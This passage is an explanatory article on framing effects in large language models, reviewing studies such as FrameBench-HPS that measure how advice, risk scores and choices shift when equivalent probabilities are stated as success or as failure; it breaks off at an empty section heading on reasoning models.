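# Framing effects in language models: equivalent statistics stated positively or negatively, and what balanced presentation achieves

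## What a framing effect is and when two statements are equivalent

A framing effect occurs when two descriptions of the same facts lead to different judgements. A loan with an 8% chance of default has a 92% chance of not defaulting, and either number can be found by subtracting the other from 100%. A credit officer who rejects the loan after reading "8% chance of default" but approves it after reading "92% chance of no default" has responded to the wording, because nothing about the borrower has changed.

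Psychologists have documented framing effects in people for more than forty years. People now ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, whether to make an investment, start a treatment or sign a settlement, so it matters whether framing affects the models too. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on such decisions, and the recommendation changed with the wording in about a third of cases.

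The frame is the side of the statistic that a description names, here repayment or default. A gain frame gives the probability of the good outcome, while a loss frame gives the probability of the bad outcome, or of the good one not happening. The framing gap is the difference between a model's judgements under the two frames when the rest of the prompt is the same.

### Invariance and complementary probabilities

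A framing gap counts against a decision-maker because it violates invariance, the principle that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference" (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986, *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*). The paper lists invariance among the assumptions behind expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, which values an option by weighting the worth of each outcome by its probability. Theorists had already abandoned some of the other assumptions to make the theory fit real behaviour, but none had abandoned invariance, which most decision models assume without stating.

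Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, give a criterion that is easier to apply. If people recognise two versions of a problem as equivalent when they see them together, the two versions should produce the same preference when people see them apart. They say that converting every version into one standard form before judging it would guarantee this, though they thought this advice was easier to give than to follow.

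For a statistic with two possible outcomes, equivalence is a matter of arithmetic:

P(good) = p if and only if P(bad) = 1 − p

For the loan, p is 0.92 and 1 − p is 0.08. The rule holds only if exactly one of the two outcomes must happen and both statements cover the same loans over the same period. For example, an 8% chance of default within a year is not equivalent to a 92% chance of completing a five-year term without default. The rule also applies to ranges, but the ends swap, so a 10% to 50% chance of success is a 50% to 90% chance of failure.

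### Statements that look equivalent and are not

"Will repay in full and on time" is not the complement of "will default", because some borrowers do neither. Suppose that of 100 similar loans, 85 borrowers repay in full and on time, 7 pay late or renegotiate the terms, and 8 default. Then 92 borrowers do not default, but only 85 repay in full and on time. If one version of a prompt contains "8% will default" and the other contains "92% will repay in full and on time", the second describes a better outcome, so a more favourable answer to it would not be a framing effect. The complement of "85% will repay in full and on time" is "15% will not".

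Statements about default can also fail to be equivalent when one of them implies something about loss given default, the share of the outstanding money that the lender fails to recover after a borrower defaults. This share is separate from the chance of default. With an 8% chance of default, the expected loss is 0.08 × 0.40, or 3.2% of the amount outstanding, if loss given default is 40%, and 7.2% if it is 90%. "8% will default" and "92% will not default" are equivalent because both give only the default rate. "An 8% chance of losing the money" is not equivalent to them, because it implies that the lender recovers nothing after a default.

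Zhang and colleagues deal with the problem by negating the good outcome instead of naming a bad one. In one scenario, a person is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 in savings into a friend's startup. The gain frame gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss frame gives a 40% chance that it will not. "A 40% chance of losing money" would not have been equivalent, since the person might simply get the $8,000 back. Software checked that each pair of numbers summed to 100%, and two annotators checked all 240 scenarios for differences in facts, consequences or severity. A small drawback is that only the loss sentence contains a "not", so the two sentences differ in grammar as well as in the outcome they describe.

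A single word beside a correct number can also make a presentation unbalanced. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026), models could read short cards about each option before choosing. In scenarios where the gamble had a 10% to 50% chance of success, one card gave the chance of failure as "Likely (est. 50–90%)". The range is the exact complement of the chance of success, but "likely" adds an evaluation, which is doubtful when the chance of failure is 50%.

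The equivalence described so far is logical, meaning that each statement can be derived from the other. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects*, distinguish this from information equivalence because a listener may learn something from a speaker's choice of wording. Showing that two statements are logically equivalent therefore does not settle whether it can be reasonable to respond to them differently.

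### Three kinds of framing

Researchers have used the word "framing" for rather different experiments. In *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) argued that this explained much of the disagreement among studies of people, and they sorted the experiments into attribute, risky-choice and goal framing.

In attribute framing, people evaluate something after one of its properties is described in positive or negative terms. The standard example is minced beef. Levin and Gaeth (1988), in *How Consumers Are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, found that consumers rated beef labelled "75% lean" more favourably than beef labelled "25% fat". The difference shrank when they tasted the meat, which suggests that the label matters most to people with little other information. *A New Paradigm For Studying The Economic And Behavioral Consequences Of Framing* reports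 an earlier experiment in which people valued "80% lean" beef at 8 cents a pound more than "20% fat" beef.

The loan is an example of attribute framing because the model judges how good or risky a single loan is, given one property, the chance of default. Risky-choice framing needs a second option, so the example doesn't qualify, even though lending involves risk.

In risky-choice framing, a person chooses between a sure outcome and a gamble, with both options described in terms of either what would be saved or what would be lost. The choice measures the person's willingness to take a risk. A lender would face this kind of choice when deciding whether to sell a troubled loan now at a fixed price or wait to see whether the borrower recovers.

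Goal framing is a persuasion technique in which a message urges someone to act by stressing either the benefits of acting or the drawbacks of not acting. A bank might tell customers that automatic payments protect their credit record, or that without automatic payments they risk damaging it. Goal framing concerns whether the customer acts, so it has little bearing on how a model judges a stated probability.

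Some well-known experiments don't fit neatly into one of these kinds. In one described by Tversky and Kahneman, respondents chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. One group read survival figures (of 100 people having surgery, 90 live through the post-operative period) and another read the matching mortality figures (10 die). Radiation killed nobody during treatment but had worse five-year survival. Under the survival wording, 18% of respondents chose it, compared with 44% under the mortality wording. The wording is attribute framing, since it describes each treatment by survival or death, but respondents were choosing between two treatments, and neither had a certain outcome. The effect was at least as large among experienced physicians as among patients.

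### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave the best-known demonstration of risky-choice framing in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read the programmes described in terms of lives saved, and a separate group of 155 read them described in terms of deaths.

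| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the sure option | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 probability that 600 are saved, 2/3 that nobody is | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 probability that nobody dies, 2/3 that 600 die | 22% | 78% |

Saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, so the two sure options are equivalent. The two gambles are also equivalent, and each saves 200 people on average (one third of 600). Support for the sure option still fell by 50 percentage points when the wording changed from lives saved to deaths.

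Their explanation was prospect theory, a model of choice in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and in which each additional unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. Write v for the value a person attaches to an outcome. Under the first wording the reference point is 600 deaths, and saving 200 people is worth more than a third of what saving 600 is worth: v(200) > ⅓ v(600). The sure option wins. Under the second wording the reference point is no deaths at all. Losing 400 people for certain now feels worse than two thirds of losing 600, or v(−400) < ⅔ v(−600), and the gamble wins. (The full theory also adjusts how people weigh the probabilities; for these problems the adjustment pushes in the same direction.)

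Kahneman and Tversky report that the framing effect persists even when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes. Respondents who then see their two answers side by side are puzzled. Even after rereading, they still want the sure option in one version and the gamble in the other, though they also want to be consistent.

"200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, while the description of the gamble gives both possible outcomes. Readers must infer the missing half of the sure option, and they may not all infer the same thing. According to *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, changing whether the descriptions give the positive side, the negative side or both can amplify, remove or reverse the usual pattern. So the switch between "saved" and "die" probably doesn't explain the whole 50-point swing, and some of it may come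 from what each description leaves out.

Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, gave a problem of this type to the early chatbots ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Each picked one programme under the positive wording and the other under the negative wording, although Bard answered consistently when they retested it five months later. These results support only limited conclusions because the prompt told the models to imagine being human, which may well have led them to answer as people do. The disease problem is also so famous that their training data may have included both it and the textbook result. Chandramouli and Gernand raise this concern about such tests in general.

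### How researchers obtain a model's judgement

To test a model, researchers send it a text called a prompt. Zhang and colleagues describe the decision, add one sentence stating the probability, and ask "What should I do?" They then use a fixed instruction to have the model recommend yes, no or uncertain, score risk and other qualities from 1 to 5, and give a brief explanation. Only the probability sentence changes between frames.

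The model builds a reply one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each step it scores every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token. The probabilities depend on a setting called temperature. A token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature, so a lower temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely. Suppose "yes" and "no" are the only candidates and the model would choose "yes" 60% of the time at temperature 1. It would choose "yes" about 69% of the time at temperature 0.5, and always at temperature 0, which by convention means taking the highest-scoring token.

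Temperature affects what a framing gap looks like. Say the chance of "yes" is 60% under the gain frame and 48% under the loss frame. At temperature 1, with enough repetitions, the researcher sees a gap of 12 percentage points. At temperature 0, the answer flips from "yes" to "no". If the loss frame lowered the chance only to 52%, the answer at temperature 0 would stay "yes" and the researcher would see no gap. Zhang and colleagues used temperature 0. Identical prompts can still produce different answers at that setting, so in a follow-up test with three models they generated every answer three times to see how much the answers varied when the prompt stayed the same.

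Chandramouli and Gernand instead set the temperature to 1.0 and ran each model 30 times in every condition. Thirty runs are few for measuring a small effect. In the 60% and 48% example, the standard error would be about 13 points, larger than the 12-point gap. Their main comparison pools four topics, for 120 runs per frame, which roughly halves that error. They also shuffled whether the safe option appeared as A or B, because a model might favour one letter.

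Their original scenarios did not keep all else equal, because the disease outbreak and the reserve fund always appeared as gains, and the storm and the wildfire always appeared as losses. A model that gambled more in the loss scenarios might have been responding to the subject rather than the frame. They therefore wrote a mirrored version of each scenario, with the same facts in the opposite frame, so that "200 people are saved for certain" became "400 people will die for certain".

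Finally, each frame needs its own conversation. A model's reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation, so if the loss version follows the gain version and its answer, the model may repeat that answer or identify the two versions as equivalent. Most experimenters with human subjects avoid a similar problem by showing each person only one frame. Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2002) wanted both answers from each of their 102 participants, so they held two sessions a week apart. With a model, starting a new conversation is enough, provided the service carries over no memory from the old one, and the researcher can repeat the comparison on the same model as often as the budget allows.

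## The same probability stated as success or as failure

GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2023, showed attribute framing in a test reported in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (Suri, Slater and colleagues, 2023). The researchers described a drug trial with 100 ill patients and asked the model how a doctor would rate the medicine from 1 to 7. It answered 5 whenever the prompt reported that 70 patients had improved and 4 whenever the prompt reported that 30 had not. People who read nearly the same prompts gave average ratings of 5.2 and 4.6. The researchers ran each version 11 times, but the model's answers never varied within a version, so the result amounts to one comparison about one medicine.

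Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, ran a much larger test, with 20 models, 30 biases and 1,000 test cases per bias. Each framing case described a management decision and stated one percentage, either positively, as a value v for some measure, or negatively, as 1 − v for the opposite measure. The model gave a rating on a 7-point scale for each version, and the researchers divided the difference between the two ratings by the larger one. For example, a 5 under the positive wording and a 3 under the negative wording give a score of (5 − 3)/5 = 0.4. The average score across the 20 models was 0.41, compared with 0.01 for a baseline that picked answers at random.

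That average probably overstates the effect of wording alone. Dividing by the larger rating inflates gaps at the bottom of the scale, so ratings of 2 and 1 score 0.5 although they are only one point apart. Some pairs also may not have been exact complements, because GPT-4o filled in the details of the test cases and the researchers checked only ten per bias by hand.

Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, found a far larger framing effect in a single medical case. They had GPT-4 answer as 500 different clinicians, each of whom read both versions of a lung cancer case. GPT-4 recommended surgery in 75% of answers when the case gave survival figures and in 12% when it gave mortality figures, as Petrova (2025) reports in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*. That is a difference of 63 percentage points, compared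 with 34 among physicians in earlier studies. However, one model played all 500 roles, so these are far from independent tests, and Google's Gemini-1.0-Pro showed no framing effect in the same case.

### The design of FrameBench-HPS

Zhang and colleagues built FrameBench-HPS, a benchmark (a fixed set of test prompts), to measure the effect across many decisions whose two versions they had checked for equivalence. It covers healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. GPT-5 wrote 288 candidate scenarios, and the researchers kept and revised 240, with 60 in each domain. Each scenario appears in three wordings at each of four chances of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), which makes 240 × 4 × 3 = 2,880 prompts.

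The gain template reads "There is a {P}% chance that it will lead to {POSITIVE_OUTCOME}", and the loss template reads "There is a {100-P}% chance that it will not lead to {POSITIVE_OUTCOME}". For someone deciding whether to sign a settlement in a workplace dispute, the positive outcome is "a favorable legal outcome". The remaining wording is meant to be neutral, but it also gives the probability of the positive outcome, so Zhang and colleagues treat comparisons with it as secondary.

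The prompts leave out much that an adviser would want to know. The settlement prompt, for example, omits the sum of money and what happens if the person refuses to sign. Many of the decisions are therefore close calls, or at least impossible to settle on the facts given, so "uncertain" is often a sensible answer. The experiment can show that a model gave different advice on the same facts, but not which answer was better, and Zhang and colleagues separate consistency from correctness.

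The study gave all 2,880 prompts to seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba, the Chinese developer of Qwen. Of the 20,160 expected answers, 20,079 were usable. The main analysis groups each model's answers by scenario and probability, then compares answers within each group. There were 6,644 groups with valid answers in all three wordings.

### Category changes, direct reversals and risk shifts

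Write y_G for the recommendation under the gain frame and y_L for the recommendation under the loss frame. Each is yes, no or uncertain. A category change is any difference between them:

C = 1 if y_G ≠ y_L, and 0 otherwise

A direct reversal is the narrower case in which one answer is yes and the other is no:

R = 1 if {y_G, y_L} = {yes, no}, and 0 otherwise

The order doesn't matter, so a change from no to yes also counts. The average of C over all groups is the percentage of groups with a category change, and the average of R is the percentage with a direct reversal.

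The risk shift uses the model's own score for how risky the action is, from 1 to 5. With r_G and r_L for the scores under the two frames,

Δr = r_L − r_G

A positive Δr means the model rated the same action as riskier under the loss frame. For example, if the model answers "uncertain" with a risk of 3 under the gain frame and "no" with a risk of 4 under the loss frame, then C = 1, R = 0 and Δr = 1.

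Zhang and colleagues also asked for scores from 1 to 5 for the model's confidence in its recommendation and for "actionability", or how strongly the answer supports a definite course of action. The prompt did not define a 2 or a 4 on any of these scales, so the absolute values are hard to interpret. Comparing two scores from the same model is safer, because the scale should mean the same thing for both.

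### How the advice changed

The recommendation changed in 2,153 of the 6,644 groups (32.41%, 95% confidence interval 30.48% to 34.36%), but direct reversals occurred in only 0.63% of groups. The table below is calculated from the counts in the paper.

| Change from gain frame to loss frame | Groups | Share of all groups |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4,491 | 67.6% |
| Uncertain to no | 1,301 | 19.6% |
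| Yes to uncertain | 681 | 10.2% |
| No to uncertain, or uncertain to yes | 129 | 1.9% |
| Direct reversal | 42 | 0.6% |

Nearly all the changes (98.1%) involve "uncertain", and they run mostly one way. In 1,982 of those 2,111 cases the loss wording produced the less favourable advice, and in 129 it produced the more favourable advice. If the models had simply been erratic, the two directions should have been about equally common. (Answers to an identical prompt vary much less than answers to the two frames.)

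The risk scores moved in the same direction, by an average of 0.285 points (confidence interval 0.259 to 0.311), and the average shift was positive for all seven models. Each score is a whole number, so this average could mean that the loss wording raised the score by one point in about 29% of groups and left it unchanged in the rest.

Actionability was 0.230 points higher under the loss frame. The most common change was from "uncertain" to "no", which would raise actionability because firm advice against an action is still definite advice.

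### Why direct reversals miss most of the effect

Direct reversals account for 42 of the 2,153 changes, or about 2%. A researcher who counted only reversals would conclude that framing did not change the advice in more than 99% of groups. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would look consistent because it had no reversals, although its recommendation changed in almost 23% of groups.

Such a count leaves out changes to or from "uncertain", which are not reversals but can have real consequences. A bank might approve every loan a model marks "yes", reject every loan it marks "no" and send the uncertain ones to a loan officer. If the loss wording changes the model's answer from "uncertain" to "no", the applicant loses the chance of a human review. If it changes the answer from "yes" to "uncertain", the applicant has to wait for a review that the gain wording would have made unnecessary.

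The reversal rate also depends on which answers the prompt allows. A model that leans slightly towards yes under one wording and slightly towards no under the other can answer "uncertain" to at least one of them. If only yes and no were allowed, some of the 1,301 changes from "uncertain" to "no" would become reversals and others would disappear, but we can't work out how many from the published counts. The 0.63% therefore doesn't contradict the 63-point swing that Wang and Redelmeier found in GPT-4. They measured how often the model recommended surgery, which is a different quantity.

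Average accuracy can also hide framing effects. *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions in law, medicine and finance with an added set of simulated robot instructions, found that models with moderate average accuracy could have almost no consistency across different framings and phrasings of the same question. This is less surprising given that a model that answers each of six versions of a question correctly 60% of the time, with independent errors, gets all six right only about 5% of the time (0.6⁶).

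The average shift in risk or confidence can understate how much individual answers change, because rises and falls cancel out. In FrameBench-HPS, self-rated confidence was 0.352 points higher on average under the loss frame, but the average size of the change, ignoring its direction, was 0.702 points. Many answers must therefore have become less confident under the loss frame.

### Differences between models

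The headline figure of 32% is an average over models that behave rather differently.

| Model | Category changes | Direct reversals | Risk shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.33% | 1.98% | 0.729 |
| GPT-5 | 33.40% | 1.47% | 0.282 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.56% | 0.21% | 0.143 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.17% | 0.21% | 0.448 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.38% | 0.43% | 0.069 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.81% | 0.00% | 0.195 |
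| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.58% | 0.11% | 0.115 |

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, changed its recommendation in nearly two thirds of groups. Without it, the average falls to about 27%, but the lowest rate in the table is still above 20%, so the effect doesn't depend on one weak model.

The table gives little evidence that newer models are reliably steadier. GPT-5 changed its advice more often than GPT-4.1-mini, which came out earlier in the same year. Malberg and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size or general ability and its susceptibility to the 30 biases they tested. Their smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had the lowest framing score, 0.10, but it failed to choose an answer in a third of all their test cases.

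GPT-4.1-mini's risk shift was three times Gemini 2.5 Pro's, yet Gemini changed its recommendation slightly more often, so a larger risk shift does not always go with more frequent changes of advice. Banks could reach different conclusions about which model to trust depending on whether they use its risk score or its recommendation, and each should test the output it uses.

### Differences between probabilities

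The framing gap was widest when success was unlikely. The following averages pool all seven models and all four domains.

| Chance of success | Number in the gain sentence | Number in the loss sentence | Risk shift | Confidence, loss minus gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 80% | 0.535 | 0.794 |
| 40% | 40% | 60% | 0.287 | 0.555 |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| 80% | 80% | 20% | 0.109 | −0.138 |

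When the chance of success was 20%, the loss frame described it as an 80% chance of failure. The models then scored the action as riskier than when they read "a 20% chance of success", and they were more confident in their advice. When the chance of success was 80%, the difference in risk scores was only a fifth as large, and the models were slightly more confident under the gain frame. Actionability changed similarly. A test run only at 80% would have suggested that framing hardly affects risk scores, while one run only at 20% would have shown an effect nearly twice as large as the average.

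### What human readers noticed

To test whether a shift in a model's scores also shows in the advice a person reads, Zhang and colleagues drew 140 pairs of answers, each from a different scenario, and balanced them across models, domains and probabilities. Three annotators with backgrounds in computer science rated every answer from 1 to 5 without seeing the model's name, its numerical scores or the frame. The blinding may have been imperfect, since a short explanation can repeat the number from the prompt and so reveal the frame.

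The annotators judged that answers to loss prompts presented the action as riskier than answers to gain prompts did, with average ratings of 3.51 and 3.24. They also rated the answers to loss prompts as more directive (3.55 against 3.23), meaning that these answers steered the reader more firmly towards or away from the action. Both differences are about the same size as the shift in the models' own risk scores, and both are very unlikely to be due to chance.

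There was no reliable difference in how certain the answers sounded (3.44 against 3.36), even though the models had rated themselves as more confident under the loss frame. So a model's numerical confidence may change without the reader noticing any difference in the text.

The annotators agreed only moderately. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.572 for risk, 0.480 for directiveness and 0.419 for certainty. Their risk ratings tracked the models' risk scores fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.704, but the correlation between their directiveness ratings and the models' actionability scores was just 0.307. So the risk shift looks like a reasonable guide to what a reader would perceive, and the actionability figures deserve less weight.

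### Conversational prompts and real sentences

Because people seldom use templates when they ask a chatbot for advice, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of their scenarios by hand as conversational prompts, keeping every fact and number and adding no emotion or argument. In the follow-up test with three models, the category-change rate was 36.81% with the original templates and 34.20% with the conversational prompts, a difference small enough to be chance. The average risk shift was 0.363 in both.

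With conversational prompts, GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation in 56.5% of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 32.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 14.1%. In the full benchmark, however, Gemini had changed more often than Claude. The reversal could come from the conversational style or from the 32 scenarios used, so a bank choosing between the two would need to test them on its own prompts.

*Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts* (Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky, 2025) started from sentences people had written, whereas even the conversational prompts began as synthetic scenarios. Its dataset, WildFrame, contains 1,000 sentences from Amazon reviews, half of them clearly positive and half clearly negative. GPT-4 extended each sentence with a clause of the opposite sentiment. Five people and eleven models then judged whether the extended text was positive or negative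 overall.

The models' judgements correlated with the people's at 0.52 or higher. Among OpenAI's models, the correlation rose from 0.52 for GPT-3.5 to 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for GPT-5-mini. For the human majority and every model except GPT-4o, adding a positive clause to a negative sentence changed the overall judgement more often than adding a negative clause to a positive one.

WildFrame defines framing much more broadly than FrameBench-HPS. The added clause brings in new information, so the texts with and without it are not equivalent. For example, a reviewer who loves a pot but finds it a little too small has reported a fault that "we love this pot" leaves out, so a reader can reasonably think less of the pot. (All five people still judged this review positive, while GPT-5-mini judged it negative.) When Lior and colleagues had another model write a different added clause for the same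 sentence, the models' judgements changed in about 55% of cases, as one would expect if they were responding to the content.

The stronger effect of positive clauses is also hard to apply to probabilities. The positive clauses may simply have been more persuasive than the negative ones, or the original complaints may have been milder than the original praise. WildFrame's approach resembles adding "but the borrower has repaid two earlier loans" to an 8% chance of default. A model might well rate the loan more favorably as a result, which would be justified because the clause adds relevant information about the borrower.

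### Applying the results to the loan

The loan's 92% chance of avoiding default is above the range Zhang and colleagues tested. The risk shift they measured falls steadily as success becomes more likely, from 0.535 at 20% to 0.109 at 80%. Extending the line between the last two points gives a shift of about 0.05 at 92%, and a straight line fitted to all four points gives roughly zero. Either shift would be too small to notice in a single answer. But the trend may not continue in a straight line, and the averages combine GPT-4o-mini, which was very sensitive to framing, with much less sensitive models.

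A more specific reason to doubt the extrapolation is that lenders have a standard for judging the odds. The benchmark's prompts give none, so an 80% chance of success sounds good. Take the earlier example with an expected loss of 3.2%, and suppose the loan runs for one year. If the lender earns 4% on loans that don't default, it makes a small profit on average (0.92 × 4% is about 3.7%). If it earns 3%, it loses money. An 8% chance of default can therefore put a loan on the border between approval and rejection, even though a 92% chance of repayment sounds safe. Framing seems likely to matter most in close decisions, though FrameBench-HPS wasn't built to test this. If it does, the gap for such a loan could be larger than the trend suggests.

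The wording also differs, because the loss template negates a good event, while "default" names a bad one. In the loan example, the "not" therefore falls in the gain frame, where the natural wording is "a 92% chance of not defaulting". Studies with people often use a separate word for each outcome. *Computational meaningfulness as the source of beneficial cognitive biases* cites an experiment in which participants rated a basketball player more highly after reading about shots made than after reading about shots missed.

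The models in FrameBench-HPS seem to have taken in the "not" in the loss wording and still responded to whether the sentence gave the chance of success or of failure. At a 20% chance of success, a model that overlooked the "not" would read the loss wording as an 80% chance of success and score the action as less risky. Instead, the loss wording raised the risk score most at that level, so overlooking the "not" is unlikely to explain the framing effect in general.

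It is still unknown whether a blunt word such as "default" would move them further. A direct test would state the good and bad outcomes of the same loan, each with and without "not": a 92% chance that the borrower will avoid default, a 92% chance that the borrower will not default, an 8% chance that the borrower will default, and an 8% chance that the borrower will not avoid default. The last version is clumsy, but it matches the benchmark's loss template most closely. If the risk score is higher for "will default" than for "will not avoid default", the difference comes from the wording, because both sentences give the same 8% chance of default.

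## Choices between a sure outcome and a gamble

Suppose a struggling borrower owes a lender $1,000, and a debt buyer offers $500 for the loan today. If the lender waits instead, it has a 60% chance of recovering $900 and a 40% chance of recovering nothing. The expected value of waiting is 0.60 × $900 = $540, or $40 more than selling. A prompt can also describe this choice in terms of losses. Selling loses $500 for certain, while waiting has a 60% chance of losing $100 and a 40% chance of losing $1,000. The expected loss from waiting is $460, which is again $40 better than selling.

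Unlike FrameBench-HPS, tests of this kind make the model pick an option, so it can't answer "uncertain", and give it the payoffs as well as the probabilities, so it can calculate an expected value. A cautious lender may have good reason to take the $500 even if the gamble has a higher expected value. Invariance requires only that a lender who would sell under one description would also sell under the other.

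### The same money described as a win or a loss

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tests twelve models on a problem that Kahneman and Tversky first put to people in 1979. In one version, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between a certain gain of $500 and a 50% chance of winning $1,000. In the other, it has received $2,000 and chooses between a certain loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, the model ends up with $1,500 if it takes the sure option and either $1,000 or $2,000 if it gambles.

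GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the sure option in the first version and gambled in the second, as most people do, in all of each model's 100 answers. Llama 3 70B took the sure option in both versions every time. Both versions appeared in one prompt, with an instruction to treat them as separate, and seeing them together should have made their equivalence easier to notice. The three models that switched may have been repeating a published result, since the problem is decades old and all 300 of their answers followed the textbook pattern.

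The problem was one of six about preferences, and on these six the newer models behaved more like people than the older ones did. Claude 2 usually gave the typical human answer on one of the six, the small Claude 3 Haiku on three and the large Claude 3 Opus on four. On ten questions about beliefs, such as whether a run of heads makes tails more likely, the newer models behaved less like people. Gemini 1.0 Pro usually answered two of the ten correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

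Bini and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training stage in which people's ratings steer a model's answers, may have passed human preferences on to the models, but they didn't test this. The six questions also cover matters other than framing, such as impatience, and the newest models date from 2024. So the trend is a reason to doubt that framing effects disappear as models improve, but it doesn't show how later models behave.

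### Six models that answer directly

Chandramouli and Gernand wrote new scenarios, which makes recall less likely, and tested more recent models. Each scenario puts 600 units of something at risk (people, equipment, hectares of forest or thousands of dollars). The safe option keeps 200 units, and the gamble keeps either all 600 or none. In two of the four topics, the gamble has a 1-in-3 chance of success, so both options keep 200 units on average. In the other two, the chance is between 10% and 50%, so the gamble keeps between 60 and 300 units on average. Neither option is therefore correct in general. The framing gap is the percentage of safe choices under the gain frame minus the percentage under the loss frame.

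All six models answered without a reasoning step, which the researchers had to switch off in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Before choosing, a model could read cards with more information about the options, with the limit set at zero, two, three or four cards. The table gives the framing gap in percentage points, counting each topic once in each frame.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
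| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 (within threshold) |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 (within threshold) | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |

Without cards, every model chose the safe option much less often under the loss frame. Llama 4 Maverick chose it in 84% of runs under the gain frame and 5% under the loss frame. Four of the six gaps between frames are larger than the 50-point gap that Tversky and Kahneman found when they gave students the disease problem.

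Before most of the runs, the researchers decided that a gap below 10 points would matter little in practice. They counted a gap as this small only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay between −10 and +10. Of the 18 combinations of model and card limit, only 2 met this standard, 10 had a gap of at least 10 points that was statistically distinguishable from zero, and 6 were inconclusive. GPT-4.1 narrowly met the standard with four cards, where its interval reached 9.4 points. Qwen3 met it with two cards, but its gap then rose again.

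### Why the cards may not have reduced framing

Seventeen of the 18 gaps with cards were smaller than the same model's gap without them. There are two problems with concluding from this that more information makes a model less sensitive to wording.

First, the prompt format changed along with the amount of information. Without cards, the model read the scenario and answered at once. With cards, it first chose which ones to read from a list of titles, then received their text and answered in a second turn. The extra turn alone could have changed the answers. The format was the same whether the limit was two cards or four. When the limit rose from two to four, the gap fell by 7 to 13 points in four models but grew by 8 points in Qwen3 and by 30 in GPT-4o-mini.

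The second problem is that most of the cards count against the gamble. In the disease scenario, for example, the cards list its drawbacks: it takes effect about two weeks late, has unknown side effects at full scale and exposes all 600 people. With cards, the models chose the safe option in at least 96% of runs under the gain frame, so that figure had almost no room to rise. The loss frame left much more room, and GPT-4.1's share of safe choices rose from 38% without cards to 96% with four. If the new arguments simply pushed a model toward the safe option, the gap between the frames would narrow in the same way, even if the model remained just as sensitive to the wording.

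Gemini 2.5 Flash shows how this can happen. Its gap fell from 27 points to 7, but a regression estimated the effect of the loss wording at −2.1 on the log-odds scale both without cards and with four. Log-odds measure how strongly a factor shifts a probability, whatever its starting point. A shift of that size lowers a 50% chance of a safe choice to 11%, but a 99% chance only to 92%. The wording may have had as strong an effect as before but changed fewer choices because the cards had made the safe option so attractive.

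GPT-4o-mini's results are harder to explain this way. With four cards, it chose the safe option in every run under the gain frame but in only 34% of runs under the loss frame, even though it had been given several reasons to avoid the gamble. A bank that gave such a model a longer file on the troubled loan couldn't assume that the wording would matter less.

### One scenario and one choice of words

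For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap that remained with cards came from the disease outbreak scenario. When the safe option was worded "400 people will die for certain", GPT-4.1 chose it in 73% of runs with cards and GPT-4o in 66%, compared with at least 96% in every other scenario. Excluding the outbreak scenario, their gaps were between 0 and 3 points.

The outbreak scenario closely resembles Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, so the models may have recognised it. They may also have reacted to the explicit mention of deaths. The two safe options may also not read as exact complements, as in the original problem. A test that used only this scenario would have made both models look much more sensitive to framing than they were elsewhere.

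The gap also depended on the exact wording. Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model that was not among those tested, wrote two paraphrases of each original scenario with the same numbers and the same frame. Across the three versions, the gap without cards varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original scenarios and cards to 198 students. When students had opened no more than one card, they chose the safe option in 69% of decisions under the gain frame and 49% under the loss frame. When they had opened two or more, there was no clear difference between the frames. But the students chose how many cards to open, and they always saw the two gain scenarios before the two loss scenarios, which covered different topics. The comparison therefore can't show that reading the cards reduced the framing effect.

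### Reasoning models and expected values

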